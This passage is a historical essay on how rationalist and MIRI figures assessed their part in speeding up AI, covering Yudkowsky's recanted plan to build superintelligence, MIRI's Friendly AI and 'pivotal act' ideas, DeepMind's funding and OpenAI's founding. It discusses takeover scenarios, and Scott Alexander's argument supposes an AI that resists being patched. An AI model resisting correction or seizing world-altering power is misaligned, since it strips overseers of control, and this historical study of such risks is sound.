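# How rationalist and MIRI writers judged their own part in accelerating AI

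## The rationalists, MIRI and their plan for AI before 2015

The rationalist community is a network of writers and readers that formed in the late 2000s around two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members were among the first people to argue at length that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Critics, many of them members themselves, say the community also helped inspire, fund and staff the companies now building that technology, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

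These companies, the "frontier labs", aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI well beyond that level. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and also the research field devoted to it. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work makes them more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. The community's strategy was differential progress, which meant advancing alignment faster than capabilities. Some members now think it advanced capabilities faster instead. Richard Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers played a major role in the capabilities progress of the past decade.

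The oldest organisation in this history is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Yudkowsky also wrote much of the material around which LessWrong grew. He wrote it because, after some years of failing to interest other people in the institute's project, he had decided that they needed to learn the basics of probability and human error before they could follow the argument about AI. The institute attracted more people once he began writing those basics down.

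Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It overlaps with the rationalists, and through the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) it became the main funder of work on AI safety. Relations between the two groups were cool at first. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, would not recommend the institute to donors, though he counted it in the institute's favour that its director, Luke Muehlhauser, acknowledged the problems he raised.

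### Yudkowsky's wish to hasten superintelligence, and his recantation

MIRI's original aim was nearly the opposite of its present one. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The update dates MIRI's turn to the alignment problem to around 2003.

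Yudkowsky described that turn in a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008, written for Overcoming Bias and now on LessWrong. He refers in them to his past selves by year ("Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001") and criticizes them all harshly.

Yudkowsky recounts his original argument for building a superintelligence in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). In 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would understand what is right better than people do, and would then do it. He admitted that life might have no meaning, and then nothing would be right, but no choice could be a mistake either, so he thought he could ignore that possibility. He concluded that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, and that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over who built it. He later traced the error to an unexamined assumption that whatever is right must also be an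 argument that compels every possible mind.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor to him. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. They would have a motive to oppose his project, and the conflict of interest he had argued away would return. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather live. Yudkowsky felt he owed a donor a project that did what the donor believed it was doing. So he set out to specify a fallback morality for an AI that failed to derive any purpose from pure logic. He meant this as a small repair, but it forced him to think in engineering terms, for the first time, about how to put a morality into an AI. The following year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features for a benevolent or "Friendly" AI, an older term for roughly what researchers now call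 an aligned AI.

For a while he kept the plan but changed his reasons for it. At this stage he treated Friendliness as a precaution, because he did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he traces the break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced certain outcomes to happen with no mind behind it. Together with human intelligence and natural selection, this gave him a third example of what he came to call an optimization process, which steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, a rule that scores the outcomes. The machinery itself does not favour good outcomes, and with a different utility function it would steer the future somewhere else.

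He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design was coherent, it would have converted everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimiser in this sense, and that it was dangerous to commit to building one that is. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings do not fit the model. The objection does not refute his conclusion, which requires only that some buildable machines work this way.

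In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes what he did next, in late 2002. "I knew I had to stop," he writes. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that struck him as vain. He also rejected the excuse that he had never been dangerous because he had no working code, since he had fully intended to write it. Stopping hurt his standing among people who wanted to build AGI. They respected those who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write some, and had no place for someone who intended to build AGI but admitted to not yet knowing how.

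The post also contains an early answer to the argument that if a careful project slows down for safety, a careless one will get there first. This argument recurs throughout the later history of the labs, and Yudkowsky had used it himself. He had come to think that its proponents are vividly aware of the threat from a rival but not of the threat from their own mistakes. Being the best available project gives no protection, since even the most careful project in the world can kill everyone. He concluded that the only safe rule in his former state of ignorance would have been to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

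Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than the first powerful AGI. A team that prioritized safety was therefore unlikely to build AGI before others did. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building it sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Legg's forecast about speed has held up well, since MIRI never completed the theory and the labs went ahead without it.

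These posts are recollections written about six years after the events. Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and one commenter who was around at the time placed the change about a year earlier. Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the episode, because he found and publicly admitted a grave error in his own life's work, which few people do, but he had also held a confident and disastrous view for six years. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) includes his early career in a critical review of his record of confident predictions.

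### The plan to build Friendly AI first

In 2002 Yudkowsky stopped rushing to build AI, but he still intended to build it. Under his new plan, a small group of very able people would first work out in theory how an AI that rewrites its own code could keep its goals through every rewrite, and what those goals should be. For the goals, he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The group, or another that shared its standards, would then build the AI before someone else built an unsafe one. In a video posted online in 2011, he described the institute's mission as building a Friendly AI, arguing that someone had to do it.

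Yudkowsky had considered other routes. In a message of December 2002, which a reader quoted back to him in 2008, he said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but he thought humanity was not paying enough attention to support such work, while computers kept improving. He also expected little from governments. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he doubted that any law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. When Horgan asked for his ideal arrangement, he described a well-paid "Manhattan Project on an island", where researchers could share work without publishing it, but he saw almost no hope of this ever happening.

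Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a meeting in October 2013, is the fullest record of the plan. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained their thinking to Karnofsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so the mission was "just go do it". He said the work could happen outside MIRI, but only in a project that took safety far more seriously than any existing one, and from the ground up. He had never had much hope of giving an AGI project, thirty years later, a set of results that would make its system safe.

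His technical reason was that success in earlier tests would not justify trusting a superintelligence. A thousand good draws from a barrel justify trusting the next one if the items are similar, but a superintelligence would operate under conditions that no earlier test had covered. Each change it made to its own code could also be a critical failure that permanently warped its purpose. Muehlhauser added that the easiest way to build AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs, with an architecture quite unlike one designed for safety.

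Amodei was not persuaded. He asked the others to imagine that within ten or twenty years Google built a visual system about as good as the human one, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody could follow. He doubted that an AI with such parts would necessarily be dangerous, since it might well understand the limits of its own modules. Yudkowsky was content to use a learned visual system as a component, but he was much more pessimistic about adding a Friendly architecture to a finished system. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work developers did on safety, the later in the process they could add it. The frontier labs have since built on the assumption that Amodei and Steinhardt were defending, that safety can be added after a powerful learned system is built.

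Muehlhauser was less committed to the plan than Yudkowsky was. In early 2013 the two compromised on new bylaws, which said MIRI would build a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary. When critics said the problem was too hard for such a team, he replied that it was still better to have an AI with three times as much safety effort behind it.

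### Wei Dai's criticism, and the dispute over how long the plan lasted

Wei Dai, a cryptography pioneer and early contributor to LessWrong, had opposed the plan since 2004. That year he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to raise human intelligence. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he asked how a future team could justifiably believe it had complete and correct answers to many philosophical problems, given how past attempts had gone.

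Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, brought the case together. MIRI dropped the plan because alignment proved technically hard. Dai argues that people could have seen it was bad without that discovery, for these reasons:

- The plan relied on MIRI's own metaethics, its theory of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Putting novel and disputed philosophy into a machine of that power was reckless even if the engineering was easy.
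- Some safety problems are "illegible", meaning that they are hard to notice or to explain to others. A small team could never be confident of having found them all. If it was cautious it would never press the launch button, and the plan was pointless; if it pressed the button anyway, the plan was reckless.
- Success would have handed world-altering power to a few people whom most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted with it.
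- The plan predictably inspired others, DeepMind and OpenAI among them, to join the race, and it made calls to pause or stop AI harder to hear.

The last of these bears most directly on the charge against the community, and the most useful reply to it came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He distinguished Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI from his efforts to publicize how much superintelligence would matter. Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build had sped anyone up, because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief founder, probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful and took a very different technical direction. He thought there was a strong case, at least at first glance, that the publicity had brought AGI nearer. But it had also helped to create the field of alignment, and Dai himself had asked in 2004 for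 more publicity about the danger.

Byrnes's distinction seems right. Dai cites a talk and an introduction to an investor as evidence for the link to DeepMind, and neither required MIRI to be building anything.

Byrnes thought the other objections were true but unavoidable, because any project to build superintelligence would face them, even a large international one. In his view, they counted against MIRI's plan only if there was a better alternative. Dai proposed increasing the number of geniuses, through methods such as embryo selection, and delaying AI until they had grown up. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that having more geniuses would probably speed up both.

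It is less clear how long MIRI held to the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He recalled that MIRI's strategy in that time was to work on alignment, build a research field around it and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He allowed that the strategy might have been different during the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential. Dai had first written that MIRI planned to "take over the world", but changed the wording to a "world-altering" AI after Habryka objected.

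Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembered discussions of "pivotal acts", single interventions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. One example was melting all the specialised chips that AI runs on. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, colleagues told her that the act had to be much bigger. She left open how far MIRI meant to carry out such an act itself. Another commenter thought MIRI had switched from planning a "sovereign" AI that would govern the long-term future to planning a limited "task" AI that would only stabilise the world. The commenter dated this switch to around 2016, but without much confidence.

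Dai accepts that the plan changed in this way and says the modified version lasted well beyond 2013. His evidence for the later years is thin. He could find no clear retraction, and he recalls Taylor telling him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. MIRI's fundraising post of November 2017 supports him in part, because it still presented a minimal aligned AGI as the way out of the period of danger. The sovereign AI was a real aim until about the middle of the 2010s. The idea that some trusted group should build a more limited machine lasted at least a year or two longer, and whether MIRI was to be that group remains in dispute.

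In a 2026 exchange with Dai, Ngo defended the plan differently. He argued that, whatever its dates, it would fail gracefully. Its first step was to solve "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. In Ngo's view, a team that failed at this step would never start building and so would do no damage, while a team that succeeded would understand the situation far better and could reconsider its strategy. He contrasted this with spending large amounts of money and computing power on systems that nobody understands.

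Ngo's defence accurately describes what happened to MIRI's research, which never came near a working machine. Dai had already attributed that outcome to luck. He wrote in 2025 that Yudkowsky's ideas were far from right, and that if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Their disagreement depends on whether a team with a nearly correct theory would have noticed that it was wrong, and Dai's doubts about overconfidence apply directly to that case. Ngo's defence also covers only the research, while MIRI's conferences and personal connections had effects that did not depend on whether the theory succeeded.

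### The introduction of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel

The earliest case of possible acceleration is DeepMind. According to an article that Dai cites, its co-founder Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Byrnes points out that Yudkowsky did not yet believe AI was dangerous. If the article is right, Yudkowsky gave the talk while he still wanted to build AI quickly, a position he later disowned.

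The second contact came ten years later, at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference on the future of AI. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis speaking there in August 2010 about approaches to building AGI. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by Hassabis, Legg and Yudkowsky at the same event. Yudkowsky introduced the two DeepMind founders to Peter Thiel, a technology investor who hosted the event with the institute, and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind that year.

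Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot". Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended to him. Mallaby also reports facts that weaken the link between Yudkowsky and DeepMind's funding. Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at Founders Fund, drove the first investment. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. The company's lasting source of money and computing power was Google, which bought it in 2014.

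Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared one of its assumptions, that a single project with no competitors offered the best chance of safe AI. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended the hope of having only one project.

It is unknown why Yudkowsky made the introduction. Dai looked for an explanation online and found none. Eight years after deciding that nobody should proceed unsafely, Yudkowsky put two people who openly meant to build AGI in touch with a rich investor. He may have hoped to keep them close to people who worried about safety, or he may have thought they were too unlikely to succeed for it to matter. Mallaby relies on Thiel's own memory for how much the endorsement mattered.

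### Three questions

The Thiel introduction raises three questions that people often answer as if they were one, which shows why the argument about the community's role has been so hard to settle.

One question is whether these people made AI arrive sooner. That depends on their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their actions. Hassabis and Legg already had their plan when they met Thiel. Without him, they might have found another investor within months, or their company might have failed for lack of one.

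Blame is a separate matter, because it depends on what people knew or should have known when they acted. An introduction could have been reckless even if it changed nothing, and one that changed a great deal could have been a reasonable risk in 2010, when few investors or academics took AGI seriously.

The remaining question is whether people should now work at the labs, fund them, oppose them or campaign for an enforced halt. The past matters here mainly as evidence about whose judgement to trust. Someone could think the community sped AI up by years and still believe its members do more good inside the labs than outside, while someone else could think its influence was trivial and want the labs closed.

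## The founding of OpenAI in 2015 and why Yudkowsky called it a disaster

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Both men took the danger from AI seriously, and Altman has publicly praised Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky regards the launch of OpenAI as one of the worst things that has happened to humanity. He was all the more disappointed because the year had started well.

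### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research directions that would bring out the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. The organisers barred journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without that person's permission. About 80 people attended, including leading AI researchers and company heads. The institute's *2015 a year in review* credits the conference with turning researchers' attention to safety, which few of them had been thinking about before.

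An open letter followed within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that more than 70 scientists and safety researchers had called for more work on "robust and beneficial AI". Musk, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and all three co-founders of DeepMind signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had also given the institute $10 million for a research programme.

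In the *Full Transcript* of a February 2023 interview with Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, Yudkowsky describes how he felt at the time. He recalls a conference about the risk of AI disaster that Musk attended. He does not name it, but the description fits Puerto Rico. He had thought that this might be the moment when powerful people noticed the problem, and that Musk was one of the few with enough technical knowledge to understand it. He says that what came out of the conference was OpenAI. This simplifies the story, since the direct results were the letter and the money, and OpenAI was founded eleven months later for reasons that its founders put in writing.

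### Altman's email and the launch

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he said, adding that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, and Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and through OpenAI's blog.

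Altman's reasoning resembles the argument about careless rivals that Yudkowsky made in his youth and later abandoned. Altman assumed that nobody could prevent AI and that the outcome depended on who built it first. Yudkowsky rejects the second assumption because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would spare its makers. Altman did not discuss whether he and Musk might persuade Google to slow down. He promised to support all regulation, but in June he advised delaying a planned letter on the subject until the new lab was under way.

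Altman's June plan made safety "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where the right use was unclear, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's fortune funds Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

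The public message put much more weight on openness. The launch statement of 11 December said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (reproduced the same day in Conn 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor better than a single, far more powerful AI could.

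OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment so that the lab would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

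### Scott Alexander's objection to openness

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It opens with a parable in which elites of the 1920s learn how to make a nuclear bomb from car parts. The slightest mistake in building one blows up half the planet. The elites fear that one country might monopolise the bomb, so they send the instructions to every household.

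Levy had asked Altman and Musk what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their technology. Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, because it assumed that somebody could use a superintelligence at all. He proposed imagining a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start level. The hope had always been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to test his AI. If Dr. Good publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on without testing it, and the most careless person in the world then sets the pace for everyone.

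Alexander acknowledged that this depended on how AI would develop. If it improved slowly, many groups would have systems of similar strength and enough time to correct them. The main question would then be who controlled them, and OpenAI's approach would make sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", a jump within weeks from an AI as clever as a cow to one far beyond any human. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but the step from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. Once researchers had the basic principles, he suggested, the rest might only require simulating more neurons. In a hard takeoff, there would be little point in giving everyone an AI, because hardly any time would pass between the first useful system and one that nobody controlled.

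He also assumed that AI would be hard to control. Computers do what their programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant. After years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally told people to drive off cliffs. Google can patch a map program, but an AI cleverer than its makers might resist being patched, and tests on a weak version might reveal little about a much stronger one. Dr. Good would therefore need a long period of careful testing, which he would not have if AI research were open.

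Alexander weighed this danger against the harms that openness was supposed to prevent. Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopoly, but competitors had overtaken it. If a company used AI to gain power gradually, the government would have time to break it up. An AI that could overpower the government before anyone noticed would mean a hard takeoff, which would make publishing the research even more dangerous. He thought human extinction would be far worse than Google taking over the world.

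The argument about control still stands, but the argument about speed has held up less well. Progress since 2015 has taken years, and the strongest systems have needed more computing power than most organisations can afford, so a downloaded design has not been enough to build one. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) raised the matter of computing resources in reply to Alexander three months later. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against large, secret AI projects, which he considered the greater danger. Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement among safety researchers in *Clopen AI* and thought that people were right to fear a concentration of power over AGI.

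### Hassabis sends the essay to Musk

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders through their chief rival, Hassabis. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to the essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The sender's name was blacked out in the version that OpenAI's critics first read, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the copy from the trial, which shows Hassabis's name.

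Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied. He summarised the essay fairly and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis wrote.

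Hassabis was competing with OpenAI for the same researchers, so he had an obvious interest in discouraging it. His email still matters to the question of blame because it shows that OpenAI's leaders knew the main objection to their public message within a month of the launch and privately accepted much of it. They did not hide their reservations completely, since in March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. But Sutskever's reply to the email dealt only with publication and did not consider whether a second lab would make DeepMind hurry.

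### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on OpenAI comes from a Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires. He wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought the net impact of the life of everyone involved was their share in this harm "plus a rounding error". He claimed that there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before the launch. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one participant guessed that he was at least half joking, but others thought he meant it.

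In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky called OpenAI "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He remembered thinking in 2015 that humanity would not rise above itself even at the very end, and said, "that is when I did my crying late at night". Readers quote him as saying "I did my crying in 2015". Big Think quotes him as saying of the launch, on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast in October 2025, "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this." He made all these statements at least five years after the launch, when he already knew what OpenAI had become.

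In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's founders worried about a secret elite getting hold of AI, while the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. Musk had once compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said that Musk's solution had been to put a "demon summoning circle in every household". He argued that even an AI that could prevent the end of the world would be safe only because its makers had strictly limited how much it could think and do, and anyone who copied it could remove those limits. Publishing such work would therefore be fatal even if the original team had been careful.

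Yudkowsky thought Musk had chosen openness because his friends were calling him a Luddite, but this was a guess, and Musk's emails point more clearly to fear of DeepMind. By 2023 OpenAI had turned from open research to selling products, which Yudkowsky called an improvement, though too small. He now objected that the company was creating hype, drawing money into the field and provoking Google into moving faster.

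### Whether there was an understanding to break

The claim about a "nascent spirit of cooperation" is hard to check, partly because the Puerto Rico conference was confidential. The best evidence for it is the open letter, because rivals and critics both signed it and were in touch with one another. But the signers asked for more safety research, and CSER's notice about the letter mentions no promise to slow down or avoid competition. If there was an understanding not to race, it was informal and covered a small circle around DeepMind, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. It did not bind Google's management, and Facebook and Baidu were building up their own AI research.

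In his essay, written at the time, Alexander said he had talked to people in the field and got the impression that competition was already intensifying, with several teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He had hoped that everyone involved would be good at cooperating and concluded that he had been wrong. To him OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who thought that Dr. Good was already losing, which would make it as much a result of the race as a cause.

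In the 2021 discussion, one participant doubted that cooperation would have survived the six years since 2015 even without OpenAI. Another replied that OpenAI had made things worse by turning one leading AGI lab into two, which are much harder to coordinate, and by strengthening the expectation that researchers should publish everything. The commenter added that OpenAI had published the methods behind its GPT language models and the "scaling laws", the finding that such models improve predictably as they grow, and that this had drawn in new companies and investors. The same commenter conceded that most of this would probably have happened later anyway.

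One reader suggested in reply that because OpenAI had less money than DeepMind, its discovery of what large language models could do left more time before anyone could afford to build AGI. Someone else compared open research to the inspections in nuclear arms treaties, which let each side see that the other is not cheating. The answer was that the leading labs could share information privately, without bringing in more contenders.

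The evidence supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI probably sped up and intensified a race that had already started, and its founders ended any chance that goodwill among a few people would lead to restraint. Nobody has produced evidence that this chance was large.

### Whether Google alone would have been safer

According to Windows Central, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety. In his account, Altman, Musk and Sutskever did not trust Hassabis with so much power, and they "torpedoed" the plan by founding OpenAI. That plan is close to Alexander's picture of Dr. Good using his lead to run tests. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one of the few early public criticisms of the company, likewise argued that a close competitor could only make DeepMind more dangerous.

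The plan could have worked only if DeepMind's lead had lasted for years and Google had let Hassabis use it as he wished. Musk had reasons to doubt Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's claim that Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Musk made the claim as the trial of his lawsuit opened, when he was running an AI company himself, so it is weak evidence about what Google would have done.

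Yudkowsky does not believe that DeepMind would have succeeded on its own. When the Bankless hosts suggested that the answer was to keep the knowledge private, he replied that keeping everything closed and in the right hands "will also kill you", only with more dignity. He thinks OpenAI destroyed the possibility that the people involved would recognise the problem and stop racing.

Others in the community thought that the labs it had influenced were better than the likely alternatives. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, but wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had been a net-positive influence. One LessWrong commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or from a large technology company with no interest in the danger. The commenter considered it a clear win that OpenAI and DeepMind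 were ahead, and thought Yudkowsky deserved the credit. A participant in the 2021 discussion added that people who study safety without building anything can lose touch with reality, whereas OpenAI had to test its ideas on real systems.

The case for OpenAI depends heavily on what its safety researchers would have done otherwise. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that they could probably have worked at DeepMind, and that most of the best ones had left OpenAI by 2021. If so, OpenAI added competition without adding much safety work. OpenAI looks better when compared with a careless company, but that comparison assumes such a company would otherwise have taken the lead, even though DeepMind was well ahead in 2015.

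### What Yudkowsky has said about his own part

Yudkowsky does not include himself in his condemnation of the people who launched OpenAI, and he took no part in the launch, but he may have contributed to it indirectly. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, writes that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress helped shape OpenAI. Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, had met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky, so that introduction may have helped alarm OpenAI's founders about DeepMind five years later.

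In 2021 a member of the EA movement concluded from Yudkowsky's Twitter thread that, if the launch was as harmful as he said, anyone who had helped to popularise AI risk shared some of the responsibility. Even a small share, the member argued, might outweigh all the good that the AI safety movement had done. Yudkowsky had not drawn this conclusion himself.

Yudkowsky says little on record about his own responsibility. In the *Full Transcript* he credits himself and MIRI with the world not walking into the danger completely blind. He says that MIRI's research mostly failed, which he considers respectable because nobody could have known in advance. He is more critical about publicity. He thought the interview would most likely do more harm than good, because listeners would rush off with clever ideas of their own, and he refused to name a lab he thought was ahead of OpenAI in case listeners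 went to work there. These worries are about what his words might do in 2023, and he does not apply them to the years before 2015.

Some readers believe Yudkowsky has admitted more. One wrote on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had admitted his main achievement was getting people interested in AI and helping OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence. Another vaguely remembered similar statements but could recall only a tweet that blamed Musk. The confession in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts predates the introduction to Thiel and concerns only the AI he had once wanted to build himself.

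## The few public objections to the labs, 2016 to 2022

Between OpenAI's launch and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the community rarely debated publicly whether the labs were doing harm. In *What just happened?*, Ngo can list only a handful of discussions from those years. Meanwhile, people worried about AI risk were taking jobs at OpenAI, and many others saw its staff as friends and allies. Arguments against opposing AI developers date back to at least 2016.

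### The reasoning of 2016

That year, members of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, debated why people in AI safety were not trying to slow AI research. One commenter's understanding was that trying would antagonise most AI researchers and barely slow them, and that it seemed more valuable to build alliances with them and persuade them to care about safety.

Another commenter argued that AI researchers had much more power than supporters of AI safety. The researchers' attitudes ranged from "this is stupid but I don't care" to thinking safety was important while carrying on with their work. If safety supporters became known for wanting to slow research, the commenter warned, the indifferent researchers would turn hostile and the sympathetic ones would stop helping. The commenter compared the situation to life under a totalitarian regime, where people who talk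 openly about toppling the government end up in a gulag, and concluded that anyone who seriously wanted to slow AI would not say so on a public forum.

A longer reply objected to the gulag comparison. It described AI researchers as scientists, not "ogres or tyrants," who had watched ill-informed campaigns against vaccines and genetically modified crops, and who would solve the safety problem. It also argued that slower progress was not obviously safer, because with faster progress humanity would be exposed to other dangers for less time, and AI would arrive while there was less computing hardware for it to use. If slowing AI had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would be 0.6 minus 0.4, or a fifth of the benefit if it were certain to help. General AI research was also orders of magnitude larger than safety research, so the same effort would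 make a far bigger difference to safety research than to AI research as a whole. By this rough calculation, safety work looked at least hundreds of times more effective than changing the speed of AI.

Someone answered that the field's size could be a reason to slow it. If the same effort could either raise safety spending from $1 million to $10 million or cut general research from $10 billion to $9.9 billion, the cut would remove far more money than the increase would add. The counter-argument was that returns diminish because early money pays for the easiest discoveries, so a few million dollars can transform a tiny field but hardly affect a huge one. Someone also commented that some fields have thresholds beyond which extra spending achieves more, and that AI was strange enough to make this worth considering.

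The calculation is reasonable for AI research as a whole, but it is much less relevant to a single lab whose founders had read the community's arguments and some of whose safety staff came from the community. Influencing those people would have taken much less effort than slowing a worldwide field, yet the fear of antagonising researchers extended to the lab as well.

### Ben Hoffman's essay of 2017

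In April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the rationalist writer Ben Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on his blog and on LessWrong. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If the research did lead there, a second strong lab would make a race with DeepMind more likely, and publishing its results would help less careful groups, as Scott Alexander had already warned. If it did not, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talented people away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the long-term problem. He argued that people who had heard about AI safety would find an organisation devoted mainly to capabilities at the centre of the field.

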